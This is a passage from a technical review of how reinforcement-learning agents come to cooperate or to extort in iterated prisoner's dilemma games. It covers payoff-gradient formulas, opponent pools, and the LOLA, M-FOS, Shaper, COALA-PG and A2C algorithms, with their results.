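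If the two agents are still learning, however, neither will stay in this position. The reason is in a formula from Wolfe and Plotkin for the payoff gradient, which gives the rate at which an agent's average score changes as it changes its strategy. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability *p*₁ after the other's cooperation and *q*₁ after its defection, so that its degree of reciprocity is *r*₁ = *p*₁ − *q*₁, and use the same symbols with a 2 for its opponent. Let *b* be the benefit that a cooperative move brings the other player and *c* its cost. Agent 1's average score then changes at these rates:

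with *p*₁: (*br*₂ − *c*)(*q*₁*r*₂ + *q*₂) / (1 − *r*₁*r*₂)²

with *q*₁: (*br*₂ − *c*)(1 − *q*₂ − *p*₁*r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁*r*₂)²

Only the factor *br*₂ − *c* can be negative, so cooperating more raises an agent's payoff whenever the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds *c*/*b*. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this threshold is one half, the same one that explained why new students drift into defection.

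Extorters are on the other side of that threshold. Both have *p* = 5/7 and *q* = 0, so both have a degree of reciprocity of 5/7. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

with *p*₁: 0

with *q*₁: (3/7)(24/49) / (24/49)² = 7/8.

Changing *p*₁ makes no difference at first, because neither agent ever cooperates and so the situation *p*₁ applies to never comes up. But each extorter gains by becoming more forgiving. Suppose one starts to cooperate after 10% of the other's defections. Its average rises from 0 to about 0.08. The other agent's rises more, to 0.23, because it is still extorting, but a selfish learner considers only its own gain. If both make the change, they earn 0.26 each.

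An extorter's degree of reciprocity must be above one half, because otherwise its victim would gain nothing by cooperating. When two extorters meet, each one's reciprocity gives the other a reason to cooperate.

The formula also shows where two identical extorters end up if they learn at the same speed in very small steps. The two rates are then in the ratio *q* to 1 − *p*, so (1 − *p*)² + *q*² stays constant as they learn. On a graph of *p* against *q*, they move along an arc centred on tit-for-tat, where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. Halfway along, they cooperate with probability 0.80 after a cooperation and 0.20 after a defection, and half of all their moves are cooperative. At the end of the arc, *p* is 1 and *q* is 2/7, so they always repay cooperation, forgive some defections, and cooperate with each other in every round.

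Greedier extorters stop short of full cooperation. If both begin with *p* = 0.6, which is an extortion factor of 7, they become more forgiving until their degree of reciprocity falls to one half. By then they are cooperating in only 24% of rounds, and neither gains from changing further. Pairs like this reach full cooperation only if their initial extortion factor is below about 4.6. Real students respond to the whole history of the game and their updates are noisy, so these exact numbers won't apply to them, but the calculation suggests that moderate extortion turns into cooperation more easily than extreme extortion does.

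### Pairs of extorters in training

Meulemans and colleagues observed this change in their simplified version of the game. They had two learning-aware agents play each other after both had learned to extort naive learners, and the agents shifted from extortion to cooperation.

When two learning-aware agents met in the simplified version, each updated its strategy to score better against the other's current strategy, as a naive learner would, without anticipating the other's updates. Their strategies had more parameters than the two in the formula, but the incentive was the same. If the opponent reciprocates strongly enough, an ordinary selfish update leads towards cooperation.

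Meulemans and colleagues also tested what happens without that ordinary update. They used LOLA, an algorithm introduced by Foerster and colleagues, in which each agent simulates its opponent's next few learning steps and adjusts its own strategy to influence them. Agents that looked only a few steps ahead learned to cooperate, while those that looked many steps ahead kept getting low scores. The scores were low because each agent was trying to extort the other, not because both had simply learned to defect. When Meulemans and colleagues froze a strategy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the frozen strategy extorted the learner.

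They attribute this to the simulated opponent no longer resembling the real one after many imagined steps. The agent then learns to extort an imaginary naive learner and gets no signal from the actual deadlock. Adding the ordinary selfish update back in improved the scores. So for mutual extortion to turn into cooperation, the agents also have to learn from how they do against their real opponents.

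Weis and colleagues ran the corresponding test with neural networks. They started two students from the extortion policies learned against the frozen adapters and trained them against each other. With PPI, the students cooperated more as a game went on, and weight updates then made them cooperate more in later games.

Two extorters with fixed memory-one rules would cooperate less with every round. Cooperation between these students rose within a game, so they must have been responding to each other's play more flexibly. Weis and colleagues take this to mean that each was steering the other's in-context adaptation. Each had played only against a single frozen network, but PPI also trains its networks on recorded games between varied static agents, which may have helped them learn to adapt.

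Hilbe and colleagues found a similar sequence in a model of evolution in which successful strategies spread and every strategy enforces a linear relation between the players' scores. In a large population, extorters earn nothing from each other, so a mutant that gives in to them earns more than they do and can spread. Extorters still helped the population move away from constant defection. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extorters and all strategies close to them from the model, average payoffs fell at every population size, and in large populations cooperation became almost impossible to reach.

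Very small populations behaved differently. With only two players, extortion is expected to spread, because a strategy succeeds by outscoring the one other player, and an extorter never scores less than its opponent. This doesn't apply to two students in training, because each one's updates raise its own score whether or not the other's rises faster. A student will therefore adopt a change that benefits it even if its opponent benefits three times as much.

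### How the cooperation can break down

With A2C, pairs of extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They had used a learning rate one tenth as large as in the two earlier A2C runs, so large steps alone don't obviously explain the instability.

The gradient formula points to a weakness that could contribute. Once two agents cooperate in every round, their chance of forgiving a defection no longer affects either agent's score, so it can drift upwards as other weights change. If an agent forgives more than half of all defections, its degree of reciprocity falls below one half and its opponent gains by defecting. Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern in their evolving populations, where unconditional cooperators could gradually replace generous but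 conditional ones, allowing selfish strategies to return.

A difference in learning speed could damage cooperation in a similar way. A fast learner facing an extorter that hardly changes becomes more cooperative until it cooperates unconditionally. The extorter then learns to defect more, because its opponent doesn't retaliate. Once the extorter reciprocates too little to make cooperation worthwhile, the fast learner starts to defect too.

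A mixed pool may protect against both problems. Most random static opponents reward defection, so a student that gradually starts cooperating with everyone loses points in half of its games. This could be why A2C students kept cooperating in the full mixed pool but not always in isolated pairs, although Weis and colleagues did not test this directly.

It is also unclear whether students have to pass through extortion. The formula requires each agent's degree of reciprocity to be above one half, whether or not the agent takes an unequal share. Two slightly unreliable tit-for-tat players would satisfy it too. Extortion matters because it gives a selfish student a reason to reciprocate strongly, but adapting to static opponents might already produce enough reciprocity. Weis and colleagues started their pairs only from students that had already learned to extort. One could instead train two students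 against each other after they have learned only to adapt to static opponents. If they learned to cooperate without a period of unequal scores, the extortion step would be unnecessary. If they defected, that would support the chain that Weis and colleagues describe.

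## Choosing the opponents in the pool

A student learns to exploit its opponents if most of them tolerate defection, and to cooperate if most of them retaliate. Weis and colleagues drew their static opponents at random. A designer could instead pick their rules by hand, change the proportions, vary how fast the students learn, or alter the mix during training.

### Pools of existing strategies

The simplest source of opponents is a collection of strategies that people have already written. The political scientist Robert Axelrod collected such strategies by holding two computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. The second tournament had 62 entries, but a strategy's scores against just eight of them explained 98% of the variation in tournament scores.

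In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used these eight as a fixed pool and searched for strategies that scored well against it. The search used a genetic algorithm, which gives higher-scoring strategies more offspring, combines pairs of parents and adds occasional random changes. Each strategy was a list of 70 moves. Sixty-four gave the move to make after each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game. Each generation had 20 strategies, which played 151-round games against the pool. Each run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs from random starts.

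Most runs produced close relatives of tit-for-tat, which cooperated almost completely with seven of the eight opponents. But in 11 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat by exploiting one of the eight. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to see how the opponent would respond. If it retaliated, they usually moved to mutual cooperation. If it was exploitable, they kept taking advantage of it. None of the strategies people had entered in the tournament could do this.

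Training against even eight fixed opponents can produce a strategy that identifies which one it is playing. Axelrod doubted that the strategies that exploited others would do well elsewhere, because their advantage depended on a single weak opponent. If low-scoring opponents gradually dropped out of the pool, the exploiters would eliminate the opponent they depended on.

In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues repeated the idea with a pool of over 170 strategies from an open-source library. They trained lookup tables, small neural networks and several other kinds of player, mostly to maximise their own average score. They then held a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Players didn't know how long a match would last and weren't told which strategy they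 were facing. The 11 strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained.

The best of these never defected first, cooperated with one another, and retaliated quickly against opponents that defected. The top strategy averaged 2.955 points a round, compared with 3 for steady mutual cooperation. Extortionate strategies won many more individual matches, but none reached the top 15 by score.

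Harper and colleagues suggest that training didn't produce extortion partly because several opponents in the pool retaliate harshly. Their payoffs show how strong this effect can be. A player earned 5 points for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose a player tries one defection on an opponent that never forgives. Over a 200-turn match, it earns at most 204 points instead of 600, a loss of 396. If the opponent always cooperates, the player learns from the same test that it can defect throughout and earn 1,000 points, a gain of 400. In a pool of only these two kinds, testing therefore raises the player's expected score only if unconditional cooperators are at least about as common as opponents that never forgive.

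The trained strategies cooperated with one another even though they had trained largely against fixed rules. Many contributors to the library had deliberately written strategies that reward cooperation, so the pool already contained much of the reciprocity that Weis and colleagues' students had to develop among themselves. That may be why this route to cooperation looks easier than the one Weis and colleagues took.

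Training against a large pool doesn't prepare a strategy for every condition. When Harper and colleagues flipped 5% of all moves at random, the lookup table that had come first in the ordinary tournament dropped out of the top 15. Two of the top three strategies had trained with noise, and the other was designed by humans to cope with it.

### Rules drawn at random

Random rules avoid building the designer's idea of good play into the pool, but most of them give a student no reason to cooperate. For example, suppose an opponent reacts only to the student's last move, cooperating with probability *p* after a cooperation and *q* after a defection, with both numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, the student does better by cooperating only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity, *p* − *q*, is above one half.

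Every pair of values is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and all points are equally likely. The opponents that reward cooperation fill a triangle in the corner around tit-for-tat, where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. Its two shorter sides are each one half long, so its area is

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

Only one random opponent in eight rewards cooperation. This share rises with the benefit of cooperation, reaching 2/9 when cooperating gives the opponent three times what the agent gives up. It can never exceed one half, because half of all random opponents are less likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects.

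The reward for finding the cooperative eighth is also small. Against an opponent with degree of reciprocity *r*, always cooperating earns 2*r* − 1 more per round than always defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin give the distribution of *r* in such a population, which in the limit of error-free play has density 1 − |*r*|. The average gain from cooperating only with the opponents that reward it is therefore

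∫ (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) d*r* = 1/24 per round,

with the integral running from *r* = ½ to *r* = 1. Over 100 rounds that comes to about 4 points, on top of the 100 that a student would get on average by always defecting. To find out whether an opponent reciprocates, the student has to cooperate with it a few times, and each cooperative move towards an unknown opponent costs 1 point on average. Four test moves per game would use up the entire gain, even if they identified every opponent perfectly.

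Deliberately adding a few tit-for-tat opponents changes this considerably. If one static opponent in ten plays exact tit-for-tat and the rest remain random, identifying opponents is worthwhile as long as it takes the student no more than about 14 test moves. If the student can't tell its opponents apart, always cooperating beats always defecting only when tit-for-tat makes up more than half of the static pool.

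The number of different rules in a pool is thus a poor measure of its variety, because a student benefits from adapting only when different opponents have different best responses. There are infinitely many opponents of this simple kind, but apart from borderline cases, the best response to each is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

Steady cooperation beats steady defection against only about 7% of the opponents used by Weis and colleagues, compared with one in eight of the simpler kind. These opponents respond to both players' last moves, so each has four probabilities of cooperating after the opening move, and no single degree of reciprocity describes it. The share is lower because fewer of them have extreme rates of cooperation. To cooperate in more than 90% of rounds with a student that always cooperates, an opponent must rarely stop cooperating and must quickly start again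 when it does. About 5.6% of these opponents do this, compared with 10% of the simpler kind.

The 7% figure understates what a student can gain by adapting, because it compares only two ways of playing. For example, one possible opponent cooperates only after a round in which it alone defected. Always cooperating with it earns 1 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 0, and always defecting also earns 0. But a student that cooperates when the opponent is about to defect, and defects when it is about to cooperate, earns −1 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.5. The best response to an opponent of this kind can depend on which of the four outcomes occurred in the previous round, so there are up to 16 possible best responses instead of two. This may be why the students found it worthwhile to adapt at all.

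### One opponent that rewards cooperation

At the other extreme, a designer can use a single opponent built to make cooperation more rewarding. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, using an agent that switches between a cooperative policy and a hostile one.

The agent never sees the other player's reward. It learns to estimate its own long-run reward for each combination of moves, then applies the same estimates with the roles reversed to guess the other player's long-run reward. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of the two estimates, while the hostile policy maximises the agent's own estimate minus the other player's. A separate model predicts how the other player will respond to each possible move by the agent.

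The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how far the other player's moves fall short of what it expects from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and cooperates again.

Their version of the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Compared with mutual cooperation, a student that defects *m* times before being punished gains *m* points, then loses 2 in each round of punishment. Cooperating is therefore better if the punishment lasts more than *m*/2 rounds, so even short punishments work if the agent notices defections quickly.

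Morri and colleagues froze this agent and had it play three repeated games against a student that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the stag hunt, hunting together scores highest but hunting alone loses points. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and the lower number determines both payoffs, with a bonus of 2 for whoever named it and a penalty of 2 for the other. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round at the end of training.

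| Game | Two PPO students | PPO student with the frozen agent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 20 |

The threat of punishment was essential. An agent with only the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, less than it would have earned under mutual defection, while the PPO student facing it averaged 3.7.

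The switching agent must see the full state of the game, both players' moves and its own reward. Reversing the roles also requires both players to have the same available moves and to rank the outcomes the same way, although their exact payoffs may differ. The method covers only two players, so it is always clear whom to punish.

It was less effective in the game of apples and river cleaning described earlier, where the agent was still learning as it played. Combined reward was about 14 with two PPO students, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with a purely cooperative one, but the results varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. The switching agent also zapped its partner often. Punishment helps when the partner is choosing to defect, but in this game the players also have to work out how to divide the work.

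These results show that an ordinary selfish student can learn to cooperate with a particular opponent without training against a varied pool. But the student could be learning to cooperate all the time, which would let a defector exploit it. The opponent also had a built-in concern for the other player's reward, which the varied-pool method tries to do without.

### Learners that differ from one another

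Variety can come from mixing different kinds of learners as well as from fixed rules. In their simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents either with both naive learners and each other or only with each other. Across 32 random seeds, the mixed groups learned to cooperate, but the groups with only learning-aware agents did not.

The proposed explanation builds on the shift from extortion to cooperation described in the previous section. Naive learners give an agent a reason to move from constant defection towards extortion. Without naive learners, the agents can't watch anyone else learn, so they can't learn from experience that rewarding cooperation now would lead to more of it later.

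Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in a mixed group. Meulemans and colleagues started agents with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation, and the agents still learned to cooperate. They quickly learned to influence naive learners, but took longer to cooperate fully with each other. Influencing naive learners gave them no reason to cooperate in the first round, so they had to learn to do that from playing each other. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either, because other strategies influence naive learners faster. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

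The comparison had the same result with neural networks in the finitely repeated game, where the mixed pool contained four learning-aware agents and ten naive ones. Without the naive agents, the learning-aware agents no longer reached cooperation.

Learners can differ in something as simple as learning speed. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, populations with varied learning speeds reached generous tit-for-tat because the slow learners kept reciprocating, while populations with uniform speeds ended in defection.

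At the start, players' strategies are random, so few of them reward cooperation and everyone gains by cooperating less. Each player lowers both *p*, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and *q*, its chance of cooperating after the other player defects. For every 0.1 that *q* falls, *p* falls by about 0.05 to 0.2, depending on the player's strategy. If all players change their strategies at the same speed, they become much less likely to return cooperation by the time they stop forgiving defections.

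When learning speeds differ, the fast learners become defectors first, which changes what the slow learners gain from each adjustment. A player surrounded by defectors rarely sees a cooperative move, so it loses almost nothing by being willing to repay one, but it constantly loses points by forgiving defections. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that against a population of near-constant defectors, *q* falls 999 times as fast as *p*. A slow learner that still has a high *p* at this point therefore keeps it while *q* drops to almost zero, and ends up playing something close to tit-for-tat.

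If enough slow learners end up this way, they make cooperation rewarding for one another and eventually for the rest. The slow learners become more forgiving while the defectors are still defecting, and then the defectors follow.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked that the early phase determined the outcome by changing the learning speeds once forgiveness had disappeared. The varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave everyone in it the same low speed. When they introduced varied speeds into the uniform population, it still ended in defection, because too little reciprocity was left to preserve.

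Varied speeds also helped cooperation recover from disturbances. The researchers took simulated populations playing generous tit-for-tat and changed the strategies of random groups of players. Populations with varied speeds returned to fully repaying cooperation in all 500 simulations, while uniform populations did so in none of their 500.

A static opponent is in effect a learner with a learning rate of zero, so it keeps whatever reciprocity it starts with. Students with different learning rates might preserve reciprocity in a similar way without any fixed rules in the pool. Weis and colleagues used the same learning rate for all students in a run, so their results don't show whether this would work with neural networks. Wolfe and Plotkin's results may not carry over to neural networks, because their players calculated exactly which change would help them against the whole population and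 couldn't adapt within a game.

Outcomes are also more predictable with more learners. With only 10 players, some of the simulated populations reached cooperation and others didn't under the same conditions. With 1,000, nearly all runs ended the same way, because a large random sample contains a predictable share of reciprocators. This means that a larger group also makes defection more reliable where conditions favour it.

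### Proportions and changes during training

The two main experiments with neural networks used quite different shares of simpler opponents. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, students played half their games against static opponents, while Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents played three quarters of theirs against naive learners. Both groups also tried a pool without simpler opponents, but neither reports a series of runs at shares in between.

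In the simplified game, any share of naive learners above zero makes constant defection unstable. A tiny share may not work in practice, because the push away from defection shrinks with the share, and random variation between training games could easily obscure a weak push when training a neural network. If the share is too large, the agent rarely meets the opponents that would move it from extortion to cooperation.

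The proportions can also change over time. Axelrod ran a second experiment in which the pool was the evolving population itself, so each of the 20 strategies played the other 19. In a typical run, cooperation first declined because few strategies responded to it. After 10 to 20 generations, some strategies began to reciprocate, did well with each other, and spread. Cooperation recovered without any fixed opponents, but the runs were only 50 generations long, which may be too short to show whether it would last. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that populations evolving by imitation among a few simple strategies can cycle forever between cooperation and defection.

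A designer can also plan how the opponents change during training. Meulemans and colleagues discuss an earlier method, by Lu and colleagues, that starts with naive opponents and gradually replaces them with copies of the agent. This fits their account, in which agents first learn extortion and then meet others that have learned it too. However, A2C students relapsed into defection after training only in pairs, which is a reason to keep some simpler opponents in the pool until the end.

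Sometimes the pool has to change because the task is difficult. In the apple game, naive learners trained from scratch would have taken too long to become useful opponents. Meulemans and colleagues therefore started each one as a copy of a current learning-aware agent, so the naive opponents became more capable as training went on.

Training data can also keep old opponents in the pool. PPI reuses games from earlier phases, so its network keeps learning from earlier versions of the other students, while A2C learns only from current games. Comparing the two algorithms therefore partly means comparing two different pools.

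### How much variety is enough

Nobody has yet measured how much variety neural network students need. The closest evidence comes from the runs in which Wolfe and Plotkin varied the ratio of benefit to cost. At high ratios a modest spread of learning speeds was enough, while at some intermediate ratios only a wide spread worked. If the same is true of neural networks, the amount of variety they need depends on this ratio.

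The experiments show that the behavior the opponents' rules reward matters more than the number of rules. Eight opponents were enough to produce both reciprocators and skilled exploiters, and one well-designed opponent was enough to get a selfish student to cooperate with it. But even with an unlimited supply of random rules, steady defection beats steady cooperation against most of the opponents.

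The pool used by Weis and colleagues provides both variety and reciprocity, so their results don't show which of the two the students needed. One test would be to remove the 7% of static opponents that reward steady cooperation and leave everything else unchanged. Students would still face a wide range of rules, many of which call for different responses. If the students still learned to cooperate with each other, learning to adapt would be enough. If they defected, the original cooperation would have depended largely on the small group of reciprocating opponents.

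A second test would draw a fixed list of static opponents before training, instead of a new opponent for every game, and repeat the training with lists of 2, 8, 32 and 128 rules. A student with a short list could memorise the opponents and recognise each one from its first few moves. It might then treat anything unfamiliar, including another student, as a separate case, much as the students with labels could. A longer list makes memorising harder and a general method of inferring the opponent's rule more useful. The list length at which students began to cooperate would give the first direct estimate of how many opponents the method needs.

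## Choosing the learning algorithm

The learning algorithm updates an agent's weights using its games against the pool. The algorithms that have produced cooperation differ most in how much the training program must know about the other agents. The earliest needed the opponent's weights and an assumption about how it learns. A2C, one of the two algorithms that Weis and colleagues used, needs only the learning agent's own record of its games. Most of the methods in between address the same problem of how to credit a move for its effect on what another agent learns.

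### LOLA and its look-ahead

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a look-ahead method from Foerster and colleagues, trains an agent to raise the score it would get after its opponent takes one more learning step. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that LOLA treats that step as a function of the agent's own weights, so the update includes the agent's influence on the opponent's learning.

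Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the two agents' expected scores, ∇₁ and ∇₂ the rates of change with respect to each agent's weights, and *η* the opponent's learning rate. Agent 1 then moves its weights in the direction

∇₁*V*₁ + *η*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

Here ∇₁*V*₁ is the ordinary selfish update. The rest measures how agent 1's weights change agent 2's next learning step, and how much that change raises or lowers *V*₁.

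In a simplified case, agent 1 cooperates with probability *r* after agent 2 cooperates and never after it defects, while agent 2 cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds. With the payoffs used throughout, agent 1 averages (2 − *r*)*x* and agent 2 averages (2*r* − 1)*x*. Agent 1 loses points by reciprocating, so a naive learner's update to *r* is −*x*. LOLA adds 2*η*(2 − *r*) to this update. If *r* is 0.3, *x* is 0.2 and *η* is 0.1, the total is −0.2 + 0.34 = 0.14, so LOLA increases *r* in a case where a naive learner would decrease it.

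Foerster and colleagues used the same payoffs with 2 subtracted from each. With the 2 added back, a pair of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 a round over 50 runs, while a pair of naive learners averaged 0.02. The LOLA agents' strategies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the agents had to estimate the update from sampled games instead of calculating it exactly, their strategies matched tit-for-tat 66% of the time and they averaged 0.83 a round.

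LOLA requires the opponent's weights, payoffs and learning rule. An agent can instead fit a model of the opponent to the opponent's observed moves, but this works less well. Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid get 1 point for any coin they pick up and lose 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's weights, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. With fitted models, the figure was about 60%, while naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately.

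LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. This can lead to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where a player earns 1 point by going straight while the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two LOLA agents averaged −86. Modelling the opponent as a LOLA agent didn't help either. When Foerster and colleagues gave one of two LOLA agents this more accurate model in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents' scores fell from 0.96 to about 0.85.

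The simplified case suggests why a longer look-ahead brings back extortion. Each learning step changes agent 2's rate of cooperation by *η*(2*r* − 1). If *x* starts at 0.2 and *η* is 0.1, an agent that looks 8 steps ahead needs *r* = 1, which is tit-for-tat, to bring its opponent to full cooperation in time. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead can do it with *r* = 0.7, and one that looks 80 steps ahead with *r* = 0.55. The agent earns 2 − *r* a round against a full cooperator, so it does best with the lowest *r* that works. Two agents that both settle on *r* = 0.7 will soon stop cooperating with each other, even though each one's simulation still ends with its opponent giving in.

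To correct this, Meulemans and colleagues mixed in the ordinary selfish update, using a larger share of it as the look-ahead grew. They used none with a look-ahead of one or two steps, but with 20 steps it made up 60% of the mixture.

### M-FOS and Shaper

Lu and colleagues removed the need to know the opponent's learning rule. Their method, M-FOS, treats each complete game as one move in a "meta-game". After every game, the opponent updates by whatever rule it has, and a network called the meta-policy chooses how the agent will play the next game. Training adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total score over a series of 100 games. The opponent's learning is treated as part of the environment, so the program doesn't have to calculate derivatives through it. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the meta-policy still received the opponent's current strategy as input.

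M-FOS exploited naive learners heavily. On the payoff scale used here, it averaged 1.49 a round and the naive learner −0.14, less than the learner could have earned by always defecting. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner's updates were too small for it to find the best response before the next switch. In the same tournament, LOLA earned only 0.70 against a naive learner.

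M-FOS also exploited LOLA, winning by 1.27 to −0.09, when a genetic algorithm optimised its meta-policy. With PPO, both sides earned about 0.98, which is close to full cooperation. Lu and colleagues tried both methods and reported the better score. Two M-FOS agents playing each other averaged 0.99 when training began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them.

Outside simple games, M-FOS needs one network to play and another to direct it between games. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) showed that one network is enough. Its method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory between games and clears it only after a whole series against the same opponent. The network can then respond both to moves in the current game and to signs of how the opponent has been learning.

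Shaper trains with evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that scored higher. Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with M-FOS over 100 seeds in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. The opponents were naive learners.

| Method | Own score per game | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
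| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 7.4 | 7.3 |

M-FOS scored less than half as much when trained with reinforcement learning as with evolution strategies, and Khan and colleagues concluded that only evolutionary training worked in games this long. In the Coin Game, a method with no memory across games scored 5.4, while Shaper scored 4.6. Khan and colleagues argue that simple strategies are enough to influence opponents there, which makes the Coin Game a poor test. That also weakens the Coin Game results for LOLA.

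### COALA-PG and the batch correction

Meulemans and colleagues traced much of reinforcement learning's trouble to an error in how it assigns credit. Like Shaper, their algorithm, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), trains a single long-memory network, but it uses an ordinary policy gradient instead of random changes to the weights.

The error arises because naive learners update on batches. A learner plays *B* games in parallel, averages what it learned from them, and uses the updated policy in the next *B* games. One move by the opponent therefore has only about 1/*B* of its usual effect on the update, but that effect appears in every later game.

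Suppose *B* is 16, and an agent loses 1 point now by making a generous move. Suppose also that if the agent made this move in all 16 games, the learner would become cooperative enough to give the agent 3 more points in each later game. Making the move in just one game then earns the agent 3/16 of a point in each of the 16 later games, or 3 points in total. This is more than the 1 point it loses, so the move is worth making.

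A standard policy gradient follows only one of the 16 series of games. It counts the full cost of 1 and a gain of 3/16, so it discourages the move. M-FOS averages the later rewards over the batch but leaves the current game's reward at full size, which gives the same total of −0.81. COALA-PG gives each move the credit

(1/*B*) × (reward in the rest of the current game) + (1/*B*) × (reward in all later games, added up over the whole batch).

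For the generous move this comes to −1/16 + 3/16, or +0.125, so the update makes that move more likely. The algorithm also sums these contributions over the batch, because averaging them would make the learning signal vanish as batches grew. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the true gradient of the agent's score over the series.

The correction applies only to opponents that learn between games. Another learning-aware agent's weights stay fixed throughout the series, so the parallel games against it are independent and the standard gradient is correct. The training program must therefore track which opponents are naive learners, although the agent doesn't have this information.

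### COALA-PG's results

Meulemans and colleagues compared COALA-PG with the M-FOS update and with the standard gradient that ignores the batch. All three methods trained the same kind of network, so the comparison tests the update rule, not M-FOS's two-network design. The researchers tuned each method separately and then ran five new seeds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents that trained only against naive learners earned considerably more than agents trained with the other two rules, which defected from the first game on. In the mixed group, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, while agents trained with either of the other rules ended up defecting. With these larger networks, LOLA also led to cooperation, but it had access to the other agents' parameters.

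One COALA-PG agent could also change the outcome for an M-FOS agent. When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained against each other and against naive learners, both averaged 0.85 a round. M-FOS agents that trained with other M-FOS agents and naive learners ended up defecting.

The harder test was CleanUp-lite, the game of apples and river cleaning described earlier. Two agents share a grid of 20 cells, with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 if there is room. An apple grows with probability 1 − *P*/3, where *P* is the number of dirt patches, and none grow if *P* is 3 or more. Every game begins with three patches, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans, and an agent that cleans leaves the orchard to the other. A zap at a target within two cells succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the target for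 five steps.

In the mixed group, COALA-PG agents earned more from playing each other than agents trained with the M-FOS update or the standard gradient did. They divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. The river was also cleaner, and more apples grew. They zapped less than COALA-PG agents that had trained only against naive learners, too. The method worked in a game where cooperation takes many coordinated moves, but five seeds in one small game are limited evidence.

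### Advantage actor-critic

The opponents in Weis and colleagues' mixed pool respond during the game instead of between games. This is probably why Weis and colleagues could use an ordinary algorithm, while Meulemans and colleagues needed a correction. If a generous move makes the opponent more cooperative 10 rounds later, the benefit appears in the same game's rewards and isn't diluted across a batch. In the example above, a standard gradient would include the full gain of 3 as well as the loss of 1.

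A2C trains one network with two outputs. The "actor" gives the probability *π* of each move, and the "critic" gives *V*, a prediction of the reward still to come. The advantage of a move is the amount by which things turned out better than the critic predicted:

*A*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*x*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ is the reward in round *t*, *x*ₜ is the record of the game so far, and *γ* is a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the critic predicts 40 points for the rest of the game. The student defects and gets 2, but the critic now expects retaliation and predicts only 30. The advantage is 2 + 29.7 − 40 = −8.3, so the update makes this defection less likely even though it earned the highest possible reward for the round.

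The program adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is the sum over all rounds of

−log *π*(*a*ₜ)*A*ₜ + *c*ᵥ(*r*ₜ + *γV*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*x*ₜ))² + *c*ₑ Σ *π*(*a*) log *π*(*a*).

The term with *A*ₜ makes the chosen move *a*ₜ more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. The squared term trains the critic to predict better. The last term, a sum over both possible moves, rewards the student for keeping its choices somewhat random, so it doesn't stop experimenting too early. In the main run, *c*ᵥ was 0.5 and *c*ₑ was 0.01.

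Weis and colleagues calculated the advantage with a method that can blend the critic's predictions with the rewards that followed. In the main run they set it to use only the actual rewards, so the advantage was the discounted reward from the rest of the game minus the critic's prediction. This measure is noisier, but it doesn't depend on the critic predicting the opponent's reaction. Batches of 4,096 games helped average out the noise.

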